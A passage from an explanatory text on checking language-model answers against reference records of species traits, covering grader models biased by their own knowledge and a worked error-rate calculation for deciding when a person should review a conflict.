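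The same conflict can spoil the check if a model does the comparing. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines models that grade answers against a reference, and finds failures caused by the grader's own knowledge. If the record lists a beetle's legs as green but the grader associates the genus with brown, it may mark "brown" as correct. Ordinary code avoids this problem because it compares only the two standardised terms.

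When a model and a record disagree, the program also needs an estimate of which is more likely to be right. We can calculate this from the invented error rates used earlier for deciding when to look something up, assuming that the two make mistakes independently. For an obscure species, the model is wrong 40% of the time and the record 5%. The chance that only the model is wrong is 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%, and the chance that only the record is wrong is 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%. The record is therefore about 13 times as likely as the model to be right. For a common species, with error rates of 2% and 1%, the record is only about twice as likely to be right, so a person should look at the conflict before the program replaces anything.

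This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the two values are independent. If a language model wrote the record, both values may be the same guess from the genus, and the program will report a match.
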